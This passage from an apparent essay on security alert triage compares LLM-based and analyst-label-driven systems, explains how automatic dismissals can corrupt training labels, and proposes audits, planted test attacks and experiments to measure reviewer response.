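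Their own system, AIDA, has one agent propose a decision, a second challenge it and a third act as judge. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to send it to an analyst. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. These figures imply that about 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts reached analysts.

The test was easier than it appears from these figures. Passing on every alert from just two rules about web-server errors would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample (97.8%) with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. The poor results of the five common designs are harder to excuse, since they missed so many attacks that a very simple rule would have caught.

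*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports better results for a single model. GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one test and 34 of 35 in another, and passed on none of the 80 false alarms. The second test contained only five attacks, and GPT-5 caught four. By the rule of three, making no errors on 80 false alarms is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 4%.

Chat alerts may be easier for a model than network alerts, because most of the evidence is in the transcript and the model doesn't have to search for it. A service could test this by running the model alongside its reviewers, without letting it close any alerts, and judging the results against the 77% break-even point.

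Limiting which alerts the model can close also reduces the damage. In Canale's recommended design, the highest-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close others only when it is very confident. Over three simulated periods, the full system kept 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model closed none of the 25 attacks it judged. On three fresh periods, the system kept 57%, and the model wrongly closed four attacks. The system caught only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had set aside during tuning, so limiting the model does not make up for weak detection earlier in the system.

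### When dismissals become labels

Many automatic triage systems learn from analysts' earlier decisions, an approach *CORTEX* (2025) calls classical. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe one at the security company Sophos. For each new alert, it calculates how often analysts investigated similar alerts over periods ranging from the past day to the past month. It closes the alert if an investigation seems unlikely enough. Over six months, it cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%.

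Because the system uses analysts' recent decisions as inputs, it can adapt to a new threat within a day, but it can also spread a mistake just as quickly. If tired analysts start dismissing one kind of alert, the system will rate the next alerts of that kind as less worth investigating. The training labels also come from analysts, so an attack that everyone dismissed is labeled benign. If Sophos used the same labels to count false negatives, the 1.36% leaves out those attacks.

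A service that resets its thresholds from reviewers' decisions faces the same problem. Suppose it switches off any rule if fewer than 10% of the rule's alerts are real. One rule has a true precision of 12%, but the reviewers recognise only 79% of the attacks it flags. Its measured precision is therefore 9.5%, and the service switches it off. After that, the rule produces no alerts that could reveal the mistake.

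Unread alerts can do more harm than wrong decisions. If reviewers read a random 300 of the 1,290 alerts each day, about 990 remain unread, including 70 attacks. If the software closes these overnight and later training treats closed alerts as benign, only 21 of the 91 attacks will be labeled as attacks. Precision will appear to be 1.6% instead of 7%, which will seem to justify a higher threshold.

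The first remedy is therefore to record whether a person dismissed each alert, software closed it, or nobody read it, and to label as benign only the alerts that a person dismissed. The service can also send a small random sample of the alerts that software closed to reviewers, who shouldn't know how those alerts were closed. If software closes 1,000 alerts a day, a 2% sample gives reviewers 20 more to read each day.

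Second opinions are most useful where they could change the threshold. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports a simulation by Kim and Dán in which labelling was about three times as efficient when analysts were asked about the alerts most important to a decision. Alerts chosen this way leave out the easy cases, so they can't replace a random sample for estimating precision or recall.

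### Audits and planted attacks

Rereading dismissed alerts shows how many attacks the reviewers fail to recognise. Suppose they read 300 alerts a day, 70 of them real attacks, and dismiss all 230 false alarms along with 14 of the attacks. About 6% of the dismissed alerts are then attacks. A colleague who rereads ten randomly chosen dismissed alerts a day will see about 17 missed attacks in 30 days. The rereading takes 80 minutes a day. The colleague shouldn't know that the first reviewer dismissed these conversations.

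The service can measure the response more directly by planting known attacks in the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. It then records how many the reviewers open and how many they refer or act on. Because the service knows which conversations are attacks, one test measures both ρ and *q*. If it planted five attacks a day for 30 days and reviewers caught 120 of the 150, the estimated range for the true catch rate would be about 73% to 86%.

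If the service runs the planted conversations through the detector first, the test also measures recall. The design Canale tested includes continuous simulated attacks of this kind in place of periodic audits, although the study doesn't measure how well that works. The result depends on which attacks the service plants, because reviewers will do well on familiar attacks even if they miss new ones.

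Planting attacks among the alerts also affects the reviewer behaviour it is meant to measure, because it changes how often reviewers expect to find an attack. Five extra attacks among 300 alerts raise precision only from 23% to about 25%, but among 40 alerts a day they would change expectations more. Reviewers should know the programme exists, partly because secret tests could damage their trust in the service. The service must also keep the planted cases out of its base-rate estimates and make sure nobody refers one to the police.

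### The unknown response curve

This approach depends on a curve that nobody appears to have measured for chat alerts. *RADAMS* (2021) proposes modelling the operator's attention to choose which alerts to show, partly to counter attackers who flood a team with decoys. How well this works depends on how accurate the model's assumptions about attention are. A manager who assumes severe alert fatigue and raises the threshold will certainly miss some attacks, and operators' attention may not improve.

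A team could use the table to choose a threshold before it knows how its reviewers will respond to alerts. In each of the last three columns, the threshold with 60% recall achieves at least 85% of the best result, though it is never the best itself. The 70% threshold is best in two columns but achieves only about two-thirds of the best result under probability matching. A cautious team could start at 60%, sort the queue by score and measure how its reviewers respond before changing the threshold. With a different ROC curve, the compromise threshold would be different.

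The team can measure how reviewers respond to alerts by varying volume and precision separately. For example, reviewers could get 30 or 60 alerts a day, with 20% or 40% of them real, and each combination could run for two weeks, in random order. The team can adjust precision by adding harmless conversations from just below the threshold, and can plant attacks to count how many the reviewers open and recognise. If reviewers recognise more of the planted attacks at the lower volume, that would point to overload. If they improve only when precision rises, the service needs a stricter threshold or a better detector.

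A team of five can't detect small differences quickly. Distinguishing an 80% catch rate from a 70% one takes about 290 planted attacks under each condition, by the usual statistical standards. At ten planted attacks a day, comparing two conditions would take about two months, and comparing all four would take about four months. Each reviewer should work under every condition, since people differ in speed and caution. The team should also exclude the first days of each period from the comparison, because reviewers need time to notice that the alerts have become more or less reliable.
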